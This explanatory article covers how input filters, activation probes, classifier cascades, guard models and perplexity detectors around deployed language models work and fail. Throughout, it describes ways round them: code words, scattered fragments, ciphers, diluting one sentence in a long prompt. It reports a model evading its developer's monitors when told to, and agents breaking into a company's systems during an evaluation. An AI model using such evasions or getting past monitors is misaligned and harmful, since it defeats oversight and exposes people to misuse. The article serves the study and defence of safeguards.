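# Input filters and anomaly detectors around deployed AI models: how they work, how they fail and how they are tested

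## What the protective layers are and what "working" means

Input filters and anomaly detectors are programs that run alongside a deployed AI model and check for requests, answers or patterns of use that the developer does not want to serve. Most of these models are large language models, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which take in text, images, files and web pages and produce text or computer commands. Both filters and detectors are safeguards, meaning technical measures meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Developers worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks.

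Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but this training does not stop every jailbreak, which is an input crafted to make a model or its safeguards allow what they should block. A simple example is a forbidden question written as a scene in a play. Developers therefore place separate programs around the model. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes the major laboratories converging on this arrangement, called defence in depth, which places safeguards in the model, the application around it and the monitoring of its use.

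### One request, from login to log

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it. A security engineer testing her employer's systems and a thief might both send that request in the same words. Developers arrange their protective layers differently, so the request's path described below is a composite.

The first protective layer is the user's account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks each customer's identity before opening an account, so a user who is later banned will struggle to open another. Real developers also use the account to decide how strict the later layers should be. Anthropic vets some customers by hand and exempts them from its real-time filters, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*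 (2025). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Next, the input filter scores the request before the model answers and flags it if the score is above a set threshold. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer immediately rejects a flagged request and logs the incident. Anthropic responds more mildly on Claude Fable 5, a model it considers too capable in biology and hacking to offer without restrictions. A flag there usually triggers a fallback, in which a less capable Claude model answers instead and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the substitute is Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking requests and Opus 5 for biology requests. Users can turn off the switching, and a flag then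 pauses the conversation.

Those checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so they can block a user because of text she never typed. They cover this much because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in material a model will read, such as an instruction on a web page to forward the user's emails. Filters catch some of these attacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends backing filters with controls that do not depend on recognising hostile text, such as a fixed list of permitted network destinations or human approval for anything irreversible.

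If the filter passes the request, the model either answers or refuses. A refusal at this point comes from the model itself, as a result of its training, rather than from a separate program.

As a model processes text, it computes activations, the intermediate numbers from which it builds its answer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a probe screens all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, the system sends it to a stronger classifier that uses more compute, rather than refusing it outright. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) rates monitors that read activations as harder to bypass, in many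 cases, than filters that see only text, provided they have been calibrated and validated.

An output filter then checks the answer, often in small batches of words as the model writes it, and can stop it partway, though the user may already have received the beginning. Some output filters check only the answer. An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the preceding conversation, which matters when the answer can't be understood without the question.

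When the model can use tools and act on its own, OpenAI adds a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, whatever the user intended. A flag pauses the task until the user reviews it in ChatGPT, or stops the task for API customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitor covers all of Astra's tool-using traffic outside the company. It also acknowledges that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

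The last layer analyzes stored logs. It takes in many exchanges, perhaps weeks of them, and produces a list of suspected jailbreaks and suspicious accounts. Anthropic says its offline classifiers can outperform the real-time ones because they face no such limits on delay or computing cost. In Clymer and colleagues' design, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. A person reviews the most egregious cases and reports the user to the authorities. Log analysis can't recall an answer that has already been sent, but it can prevent the next one, and it supplies examples for repairing the filters.

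### Forbidden subjects and unusual traffic

Most of the layers on this path are content filters, which look for forbidden subject matter that the developer has to specify in advance. An anomaly detector doesn't need a list of subjects, because it compares an input, or an account's traffic, with a record of what is normal and flags anything that differs enough. For example, it could flag an account that sends ten thousand near-identical questions overnight, even if each question is harmless.

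Content filters and anomaly detectors make different mistakes. A thief's request for an exploit in ordinary English may look statistically normal, so only a content filter has much chance of catching it. An anomaly detector may flag a harmless poem written in an obscure cipher, and a content filter may miss a dangerous request in a cipher it cannot decode. Some detectors fall between the two types. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, includes a group that identifies jailbreaks by their gradient signatures (roughly, how measures of the model's refusal respond to small changes). These detectors ignore the subject of a request, but they look for known signs of a jailbreak rather than for rarity.

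### Errors depend on intentions

Two rates describe how often a filter errs. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. If it flags 5 of 1,000 ordinary homework questions, the rate is 0.5%. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. If it lets through 30 of 1,000, the rate is 3%. Both calculations assume that somebody has already sorted the requests into harmful and harmless, and much of the disagreement is about how to sort them.

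Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" soon after launch triggered a fallback to a weaker model. The question is harmless, but Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it could not yet identify the dangerous ones reliably enough and did not want to delay the whole model for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) correctly calls such blocks false positives, though they also resulted from the company's deliberate choice. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. That figure counts justified and mistaken fallbacks together, so it is not a false-positive rate.

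Anthropic has published how it wants Fable 5's filters to treat four categories of hacking-related requests. They should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware. They should also block "high-risk dual use", which includes writing exploits and testing systems by breaking into them, because Anthropic cannot yet tell who has authorisation. Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems, should often pass, though the filters still block a large fraction of it as a "safety margin". Benign work, such as debugging, should pass. Without this list, an outsider could not tell that blocking the engineer's exploit request is intended, even if she is honest, while blocking debugging is an error.

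Whether a miss counts as a failure also depends on what the filter is meant to block. Before releasing an earlier model, Anthropic tested its classifiers on two public sets of questions about hazardous science, and they blocked 64.6% of one and 72.3% of the other. Those rates are poor if the goal is "blocking dangerous biology". Anthropic says it never expected 100%, because neither set contains the questions that bear directly on the weapons it worries about. It also says the classifiers blocked every prompt from its own trial of an attack-planning task. This explanation is plausible but hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal.

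### From a slogan to a claim that can fail

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. A short example is "a lone novice with a few weeks and a small budget who wants to make a chemical weapon". Without a threat model, no test can disprove the claim that "the filter blocks harmful content", because someone defending the claim can always say that a leaked answer was not harmful enough or that the attacker was unusually skilled.

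UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes the repair of such sentences the first of five steps in its procedure. The developer turns a rule for users ("you may not use the model for malicious cyberattacks") into a requirement on the safeguards (they must prevent users from doing so), then adds the threat actors and the assumptions. A testable version might run: a person with basic scientific training and less than $30,000, working for two weeks, will get detailed answers to no more than one in twenty of a fixed set of weapons questions. The numbers there are only an illustration, but a red team, meaning people with permission to attack the system, could show that claim to be false. Published claims come close to this form without quite reaching it:

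| What the claim must name | Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Large-scale harm through one specified route | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, CBRN weapons |
| Attacker | A novice in the field with less than $30,000 | People with basic scientific or technical backgrounds |
| Effort | More than two weeks on the attempt | Weeks to months, with dozens of questions to the model |
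| Tolerated failure | Expected harm below a threshold, T | No figure; "significant obstacles" on the likeliest routes |

The bottom row is the weak one. Clymer and colleagues leave the developer to set T. Anthropic reasonably argues that nobody can yet confidently quantify the risk of an AI-assisted weapon, but that leaves Anthropic to judge what counts as "significant". The closest its document comes to giving a rate is a forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on no more than 10–20% of days.

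A universal jailbreak is a technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as a wrapper that an attacker can put around almost any weapons question. It matters more than a one-off success because the attacker Anthropic has in mind is a novice who needs help over weeks of work, and one leaked answer would not be enough. Studies define the term differently. Cunningham and colleagues require a technique to consistently beat the safeguards on a majority of the target questions, while Clymer and colleagues require an automatic method that makes the model answer as if it had no restrictions. A technique that extracts patchy answers to six questions out of ten could pass the first definition but would fail the second, so a claim that no universal jailbreak was found needs to state which definition it uses.

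### Testing the model, a filter or the whole system

Even a precise claim has to describe the same thing that was tested. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against a Claude model with no filters around it. This measures how well refusal training holds up by itself. OpenAI's figures for Astra also measure refusal by the model alone. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result shows what a customer could get out of the finished product.

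Input and output classifiers reduced the success rate of Anthropic's synthetic attacks to 4.4%. This figure measures the model and its filters together. It implies that the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have beaten the model alone. It does not give the classifiers' own miss rate, because it leaves out how they would have handled the attacks that the model refused anyway.

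A test of one filter measures how well it separates harmful from harmless text, but the score means little unless you know what happens to flagged text. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first classifier passed about 10% of all traffic to the second. Refusing that much traffic would make the product unusable, but these flags barely affected users because they only triggered a second check. The final version of the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

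Components that each work on their own can still fail together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives this as a reason to test controls in combination as well as individually. Individual tests find the weak component sooner and more precisely. Cunningham and colleagues found a clear example of combined failure in an older system with separate input and output filters. Attackers got the model to answer in code words, such as calling chemical reagents food flavourings. The output filter passed these answers because they looked harmless without the question, which it never received.

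Testing everything at once also causes problems. If a developer keeps banning its red team's accounts, the testers spend their time opening new ones and find fewer weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave bans out of the main test, tell testers when they would have lost an account, and add a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks. Fallbacks can also obscure which model is being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers of Fable 5 could not readily tell whether they were measuring that model or Opus 4.8, and that the fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%.

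The system tested may also differ from the one deployed. Anthropic's largest red-teaming results in its 2025 report came from earlier classifiers, and the company warned that the deployed ones were smaller, aimed at a lower false-positive rate and might be less robust. The difference was larger in 2026, when OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards, so the break-in is evidence about models running without those layers. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards would have prevented the break-in, but this claim is about the whole system and rests on the company's own reconstruction.

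## How trained filters recognise harmful content

Most of the important filters for dangerous subjects are language models retrained to produce a harmfulness score instead of an answer. Developers train them on thousands of examples labelled harmful or harmless, and the score for new text depends on how it compares with those examples, not on a list of banned words. Anthropic has described the process in unusual detail in two papers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and its 2026 follow-up by Cunningham and colleagues, but withheld some specifics for security reasons.

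### Turning written rules into examples

The process starts with a plain-English list of the kinds of content the filter should block or allow, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the example from Anthropic's announcement of the method, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The published constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, making or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with evading the checks on their sale.

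The list of permitted content is much longer. It covers school chemistry, medicines and cleaning products. It also covers phishing scams and forged identity documents, because Anthropic wants the filter to ignore harms unrelated to chemical weapons. Adding training examples generated from the permitted list improved the filter's robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because Anthropic sets the blocking threshold according to how many harmless requests the filter flags. If the filter gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions, Anthropic has to raise the threshold, and more real attacks then score below it.

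Next, Anthropic generates examples of each category with a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude never taught to refuse. This model writes questions covering the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any accidental refusals, which would otherwise teach the filter to treat refusals as harmful.

These examples are too uniform to train a good filter, so Anthropic augments them by rewriting each one in many forms while keeping its meaning and label. It translates and paraphrases them, changes the surrounding instructions, wraps them in known jailbreak styles and combines several of these changes. The filter then has to learn what a forbidden request is about, because the wording and language vary. More kinds of rewriting generally produced a better filter.

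Anthropic also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks. This helped the first prototype, but the company left it out of the improved version because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels unclear. To reduce false positives, Anthropic mixed in ordinary requests collected from contractors.

This method lets Anthropic respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and regenerating the training data, without waiting for real cases. But if whoever wrote the constitution overlooked a route to harm, the filter gets no training on it.

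### Training, and scoring an answer as it appears

Anthropic trains the input classifier to complete a sentence. A template describes what counts as harmful, presents the conversation and ends partway through a sentence stating whether the conversation was harmful. The model learns to supply the missing words, and the probability it assigns to the "harmful" ending is the score. Language models are already trained to predict the next word, which may be why this approach outperformed adding a new numerical output to the model.

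The best starting point was a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Assistant training teaches a model to treat a broad range of content as harmful, such as all talk of explosives, and this interferes with learning the constitution's narrower definition.

Classifying output is harder because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's output classifier therefore produces a score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. If any score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer there. Anthropic chose this design because it made streaming simpler, although it was somewhat less accurate than sentence completion.

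Training such a classifier raises a problem of labels. Each training answer has one label for the whole text, but the classifier has to score unfinished text. Consider an answer that begins with two paragraphs on laboratory safety and then turns to a forbidden synthesis. Its label is "harmful", yet nothing in the first two paragraphs is. Anthropic trains the score at every token to predict the label of the complete answer, using this formula:

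p = (1 − ω) × (score at the current token) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first, every token contributes to learning separately, which keeps training stable. By the end, only the highest score counts. This matches how the filter works in use, where a single high score ends the answer.

Anthropic tested how often the output classifier stops an answer too late, using 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. For each answer the classifier caught, Anthropic removed everything after the point where the score first crossed the threshold. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, the text already shown by that point was still harmful. Another language model judged whether the text was harmful, so the figure depends on how accurately that model graded.

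### What the first version cost

The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, which Anthropic estimated from its own prices per token and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges. The average prompt in the sample was about 19,300 tokens long, because it included earlier conversation and attached documents, while the average answer was about 600. The input classifier has to process the entire prompt again, so nearly all of the extra cost comes from rereading prompts. Anthropic had already reduced this cost by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected.

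The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's consumer service. That is about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers refused far less traffic than the prototype, which Anthropic had tuned for robustness and which refused about 44%.

Chemists are wrongly blocked more often than the average over all users suggests. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of a set of ordinary conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science problems, compared with 1.5% of the easier questions in another test, MMLU. The 2025 paper attributes the gap to the classifier's limited grasp of advanced chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of these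 mistakes.

Developers want a small filter because it runs on every request, but a filter that is less capable than the model it guards may be unable to follow a technical discussion that the model handles easily. It can then block a legitimate question for containing alarming words, or pass a dangerous one because the filter doesn't connect the steps.

### Scoring the answer together with the question

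Besides the code words that got past the older output filter, Cunningham and colleagues found a way past the input filter. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through a long, otherwise harmless text, such as a collection of computer code, and ask the model to put them together. The input filter did not flag the pieces.

Both tricks make the model less useful to the attacker because it has to spend effort on decoding and disguise. The researchers applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered questions from the hardest part of GPQA. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. The average drop is little comfort, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find versions that preserve more of the model's ability.

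The exchange classifier makes both tricks harder. It scores the prompt first, then rescores the whole conversation after each new batch of answer tokens. It can therefore recognise that a sentence about food flavourings may be harmful when the prompt defines "flavouring" as a reagent. Scattered fragments also become easier to detect once the model starts to reassemble them. Anthropic did not have to train a classifier specially for this, because its existing input classifier worked well when it also received the answer. In human red-teaming, attackers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as with the older pair of filters.

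The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair because a Haiku-sized model now had to check the answers as well as the prompts. Like every filter that works on text, it can't judge a message it can't decode. As a partial remedy, Anthropic has since at least 2025 trained its classifiers to block attempts to teach the model a cipher, whatever the hidden message says. This stops many disguised requests, but it also blocks people who use ciphers for puzzles. If an attacker spreads a project over several conversations, each may be harmless by itself, so detecting the project depends on log analysis.

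### Cascades: paying for the strong filter only when needed

Most traffic is obviously harmless, so a two-stage system, known as a cascade, saves money by reserving the expensive classifier for suspicious requests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the average cost per request as:

average cost = cost of first stage + (share passed on × cost of second stage)

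Suppose the strong classifier uses 25 units of compute per request and a lighter screen uses 1. Checking 1,000 requests with the strong classifier alone takes 25,000 units. In a cascade, the screen checks all 1,000 requests first, which takes 1,000 units. If it sends 5% of them to the strong classifier, those 50 requests take another 1,250 units. The total is 2,250 units, or 2.25 per request, about an eleventh of the compute used by the strong classifier alone. If the screen is more sensitive and sends on 20%, the average rises to 6 units per request. The average can never fall below 1, because every request goes through the screen.

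The first stage of Anthropic's first cascade used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic, so screening accounted for about 77% of the total compute. The cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier alone. Any further large reduction had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

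Cascades are vulnerable at the first stage, because a disguised request that gets a low score from the weak classifier never reaches the strong one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strong classifier alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes and the weak one screened out some false alarms. They warned that this advantage, measured on a fixed set of examples, might disappear if an attacker targeted the first stage.

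### Probes: reusing the model's own computation

A probe is a very cheap screen because it reuses the main model's activations and doesn't have to reread the prompt. The formula for a linear probe is:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The a's are the activations at the current token, the w's are the weights that the probe learned in training, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, an invented probe might have weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6 and a constant of −1.5. If the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.55. A real probe uses many thousands of activations, and Cunningham and colleagues got the best results by taking them from every layer of the model.

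By one estimate, such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The first, smoothing, averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens in a row, so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag. (In use, a running average serves the same purpose with less memory.) The second deals with the labelling problem from the output classifier. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening, since half the copies have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe can then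 score the opening as harmless without penalty, but it is penalised heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a design halfway between a probe and a separate classifier. They retrained only the last layer of a large model as a filter and reused the computation from all the earlier layers. In their tests, this slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used about a quarter as much compute as the main model. Their linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model.

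### The combined system

In Anthropic's final 2026 design, the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe's score still counts at that point, because the system makes its final decision on a weighted sum of the two raw scores, taken before the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An ensemble, which combines classifiers in this way, helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Accordingly, pairing the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two separate classifiers. It also cost less.

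The combined system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. As with the first cascade, part of that reduction comes from the newer second-stage model and general engineering rather than from the probe and the cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

Anthropic measured refusals by running the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which records what a filter would have done without letting it act. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two numbers measure different things. The older figure is an increase in refusals in a small sample, for a filter aimed only at chemical weapons. When Anthropic rebuilt the older design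 with rules covering all CBRN weapons, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused even less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final design's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs less computation. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but the traffic and the measurements are Anthropic's own.

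It is less clear whether probes are also harder to evade. Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier been more cautious, noting that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. With a separate classifier, the attacker has to fool the classifier as well as the model.

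### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind has also put probes into production, and it describes more openly where they fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They studied only prompts and left the model's answers for future work.

Long prompts were the researchers' main difficulty. The simplest probe averages its score over every token in the prompt, so if an attacker puts one harmful sentence into a million tokens of harmless code, the average barely changes. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a very long harmless text is likely to contain at least one passage that scores high by chance. As a compromise, the researchers selected a probe that calculates a weighted average within each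 run of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and then takes the highest of these averages.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
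| Selected probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The probe in the second row catches nearly everything, but it also flags three-quarters of the legitimate conversations about security, so miss rates alone can mislead. The selected probe is far more usable, but it still misses about a quarter of the attacks that begin innocently and escalate over several turns. No single message in such an attack has to be clearly harmful, so a probe that looks for a short, suspicious passage may find little. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that Google instructed to act as a filter, missed about half as many of these attacks.

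The researchers trained one probe design directly on long prompts and got good results, but this raised the cost of training 22-fold because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the chips' memory. It was cheaper to design a probe that learns from short prompts and still works on long ones.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, with two thresholds where Anthropic's probe has one. It passes requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of requests sent to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors, on the researchers' weighted measure, than either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. Google's design saves money on clear-cut attacks as well as on harmless traffic, but it lets the probe flag a request without Flash checking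 it.

They concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence, but cite earlier work in which probes outperformed language-model filters against ciphers. A plausible explanation is that a model has to decode a cipher internally before it can answer, which leaves information in its activations that a separate text filter would not have.

### Open guard models

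Developers without the resources of Anthropic or Google can download a ready-made filter, usually called a guard model. Inan and colleagues at Meta introduced one of the best known, Llama Guard, in 2023. It is a language model trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe and to name the category of any violation. Google's ShieldGemma, from 2024, does a similar job and comes in several sizes. Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether a text breaks a stated policy.

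Llama Guard and ShieldGemma differ from Constitutional Classifiers mainly in that they receive a written policy along with the text they are checking. Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training data, so changing the rules means retraining the filter. With Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, a developer can edit the policy at any time, for example to block harassment on a homework site. But a new rule about an obscure branch of chemistry will achieve little if the guard model lacks the expertise to apply it.

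Releasing a filter openly also helps attackers, because anyone can download it and test disguised harmful requests in private, as often as they like, until one gets through. Someone attacking a closed filter has to send those attempts to the company that runs it, which can log them and ban the account.

Meta's Prompt Guard, also from 2024, looks for signs of an attack rather than forbidden subjects. These signs include wording typical of jailbreaks and instructions embedded in material that shouldn't contain them. Prompt Guard is much smaller than the other two tools, with 86 million parameters compared with 7 billion in the first Llama Guard.

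### Filters for prompt injection

That second task needs a different kind of judgement from content filtering. A weapons filter can classify a text by its subject, but a prompt injection filter has to determine whether the text is meant to direct the model and whether its author has any right to do so. "Send the latest invoice to this address" is a normal request when a user types it to her assistant, but it may be an attempted theft when it appears in an email the assistant is summarising. The sentence mentions nothing dangerous in either case, so the filter needs to know where it came from.

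Prompt Guard originally had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. Meta advised developers to check outside material for both, but to check the user's own messages only for jailbreaks. Users give instructions all the time, and a filter that flagged every instruction would make the assistant useless.

Even when a filter has the source of a text, it may not be able to identify a malicious instruction, because many harmless documents contain instructions. A recipe includes a step for preheating the oven, and a software manual includes commands to run. If a user has asked the assistant to install the software, she wants it to follow the manual. A filter that examines the manual without her request can't determine whether the instructions serve that request. Output-only filters had the same gap before Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers.

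Long inputs are also hard to check. An injected instruction may be one line in a long web page, and the original Prompt Guard could process only 512 tokens at a time. Developers therefore had to cut longer documents into pieces and check each one separately, so an attacker could make each piece look harmless by splitting an instruction between two distant paragraphs.

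## How anomaly detectors work, and the assumption each depends on

An anomaly detector depends on an assumption about how attacks differ from ordinary use, such as that they contain gibberish or that they stop working when a few characters change. It can't detect attacks that lack the assumed property.

### Early detectors in image recognition

Researchers first met this problem with images. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, in a way people hardly notice, to make an image classifier mislabel it. Labelling these pictures correctly proved very hard, so by 2017 several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten such detectors, using small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The attacker did not know about the detector in some tests and knew exactly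 how it worked in others.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even against an attacker who was unaware of them. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little and two helped only on simple pictures. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it. Once Carlini and Wagner designed their attack around that detector, they succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average than before. The detectors relied on signs specific to particular attack methods, so a new method could avoid producing those signs.

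*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason for caution. A detector that is reliable against every alteration up to some distance ε from the original picture can be used to build a classifier that correctly labels every picture altered by up to ε/2. Given an altered picture, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the system gives that picture. The search always succeeds because the original picture is within range. Any picture it finds is within ε of the original, where a reliable detector accepts only pictures that the system labels correctly.

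Tramèr's theorem shows that a very good detector implies a very good classifier, which researchers had failed to build. Constructing the classifier from the detector requires a search that would take far too long to be practical, so Tramèr uses the theorem to check claims about detectors. The reported results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far better than any known, which suggests that their tests were too easy.

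The theorem assumes that the attacker makes a limited change to a natural input, that the detector accepts the natural input and handles every change within that limit, and that the new classifier has unlimited computing time. The limit makes sense for images but not for most jailbreaks, because an attacker can write a jailbreak from scratch that doesn't resemble any harmless prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that detecting jailbreaks is hard.

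### Perplexity: looking for improbable text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so it can measure how surprising a text is. Perplexity summarises this surprise over all N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. The text's perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had picked each token from 2.8 equally likely options. A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

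Perplexity filters depend on attacks being improbable text. This holds for GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated attack from 2023 that searches for a string which makes a model comply when added to a harmful request, because the strings are usually gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 prompts containing such strings and scored them with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

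Some harmless prompts had perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were short phrases, and others contained code, mathematics or languages other than English. GCG prompts are long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, which eliminated most of the false alarms. In testing, it caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people.

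Like the averaging probe that Google tested, a perplexity filter can miss a short odd passage in a long prompt. If a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average surprise of 3, followed by 20 strange ones with an average surprise of 9, the overall average is (180 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 200 = 3.6, which gives a perplexity of about 37. The strange passage alone has a perplexity of about 8,100, but the whole prompt is well below a threshold of 1,000, so the filter would not flag it. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and flagging the prompt if any stretch is too improbable.

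Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested windows of ten tokens in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), and these caught every standard GCG attack. When the researchers changed the attack to favour more natural strings, it nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the windowed one only about 20% of the time. A shorter attack string of ten tokens passed 32% of the time. Strings that were both natural and effective were hard for the search to find. Jain and colleagues contrast this with images, where an attacker can make many tiny adjustments.

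The windowed filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, compared with about 6% for the whole-prompt filter. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting that many users untenable and suggested sending flagged prompts to other checks, as a cascade does.

Google had similar results with prompt injection. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter can run with almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities it needs.

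### Changing the prompt and taking a vote

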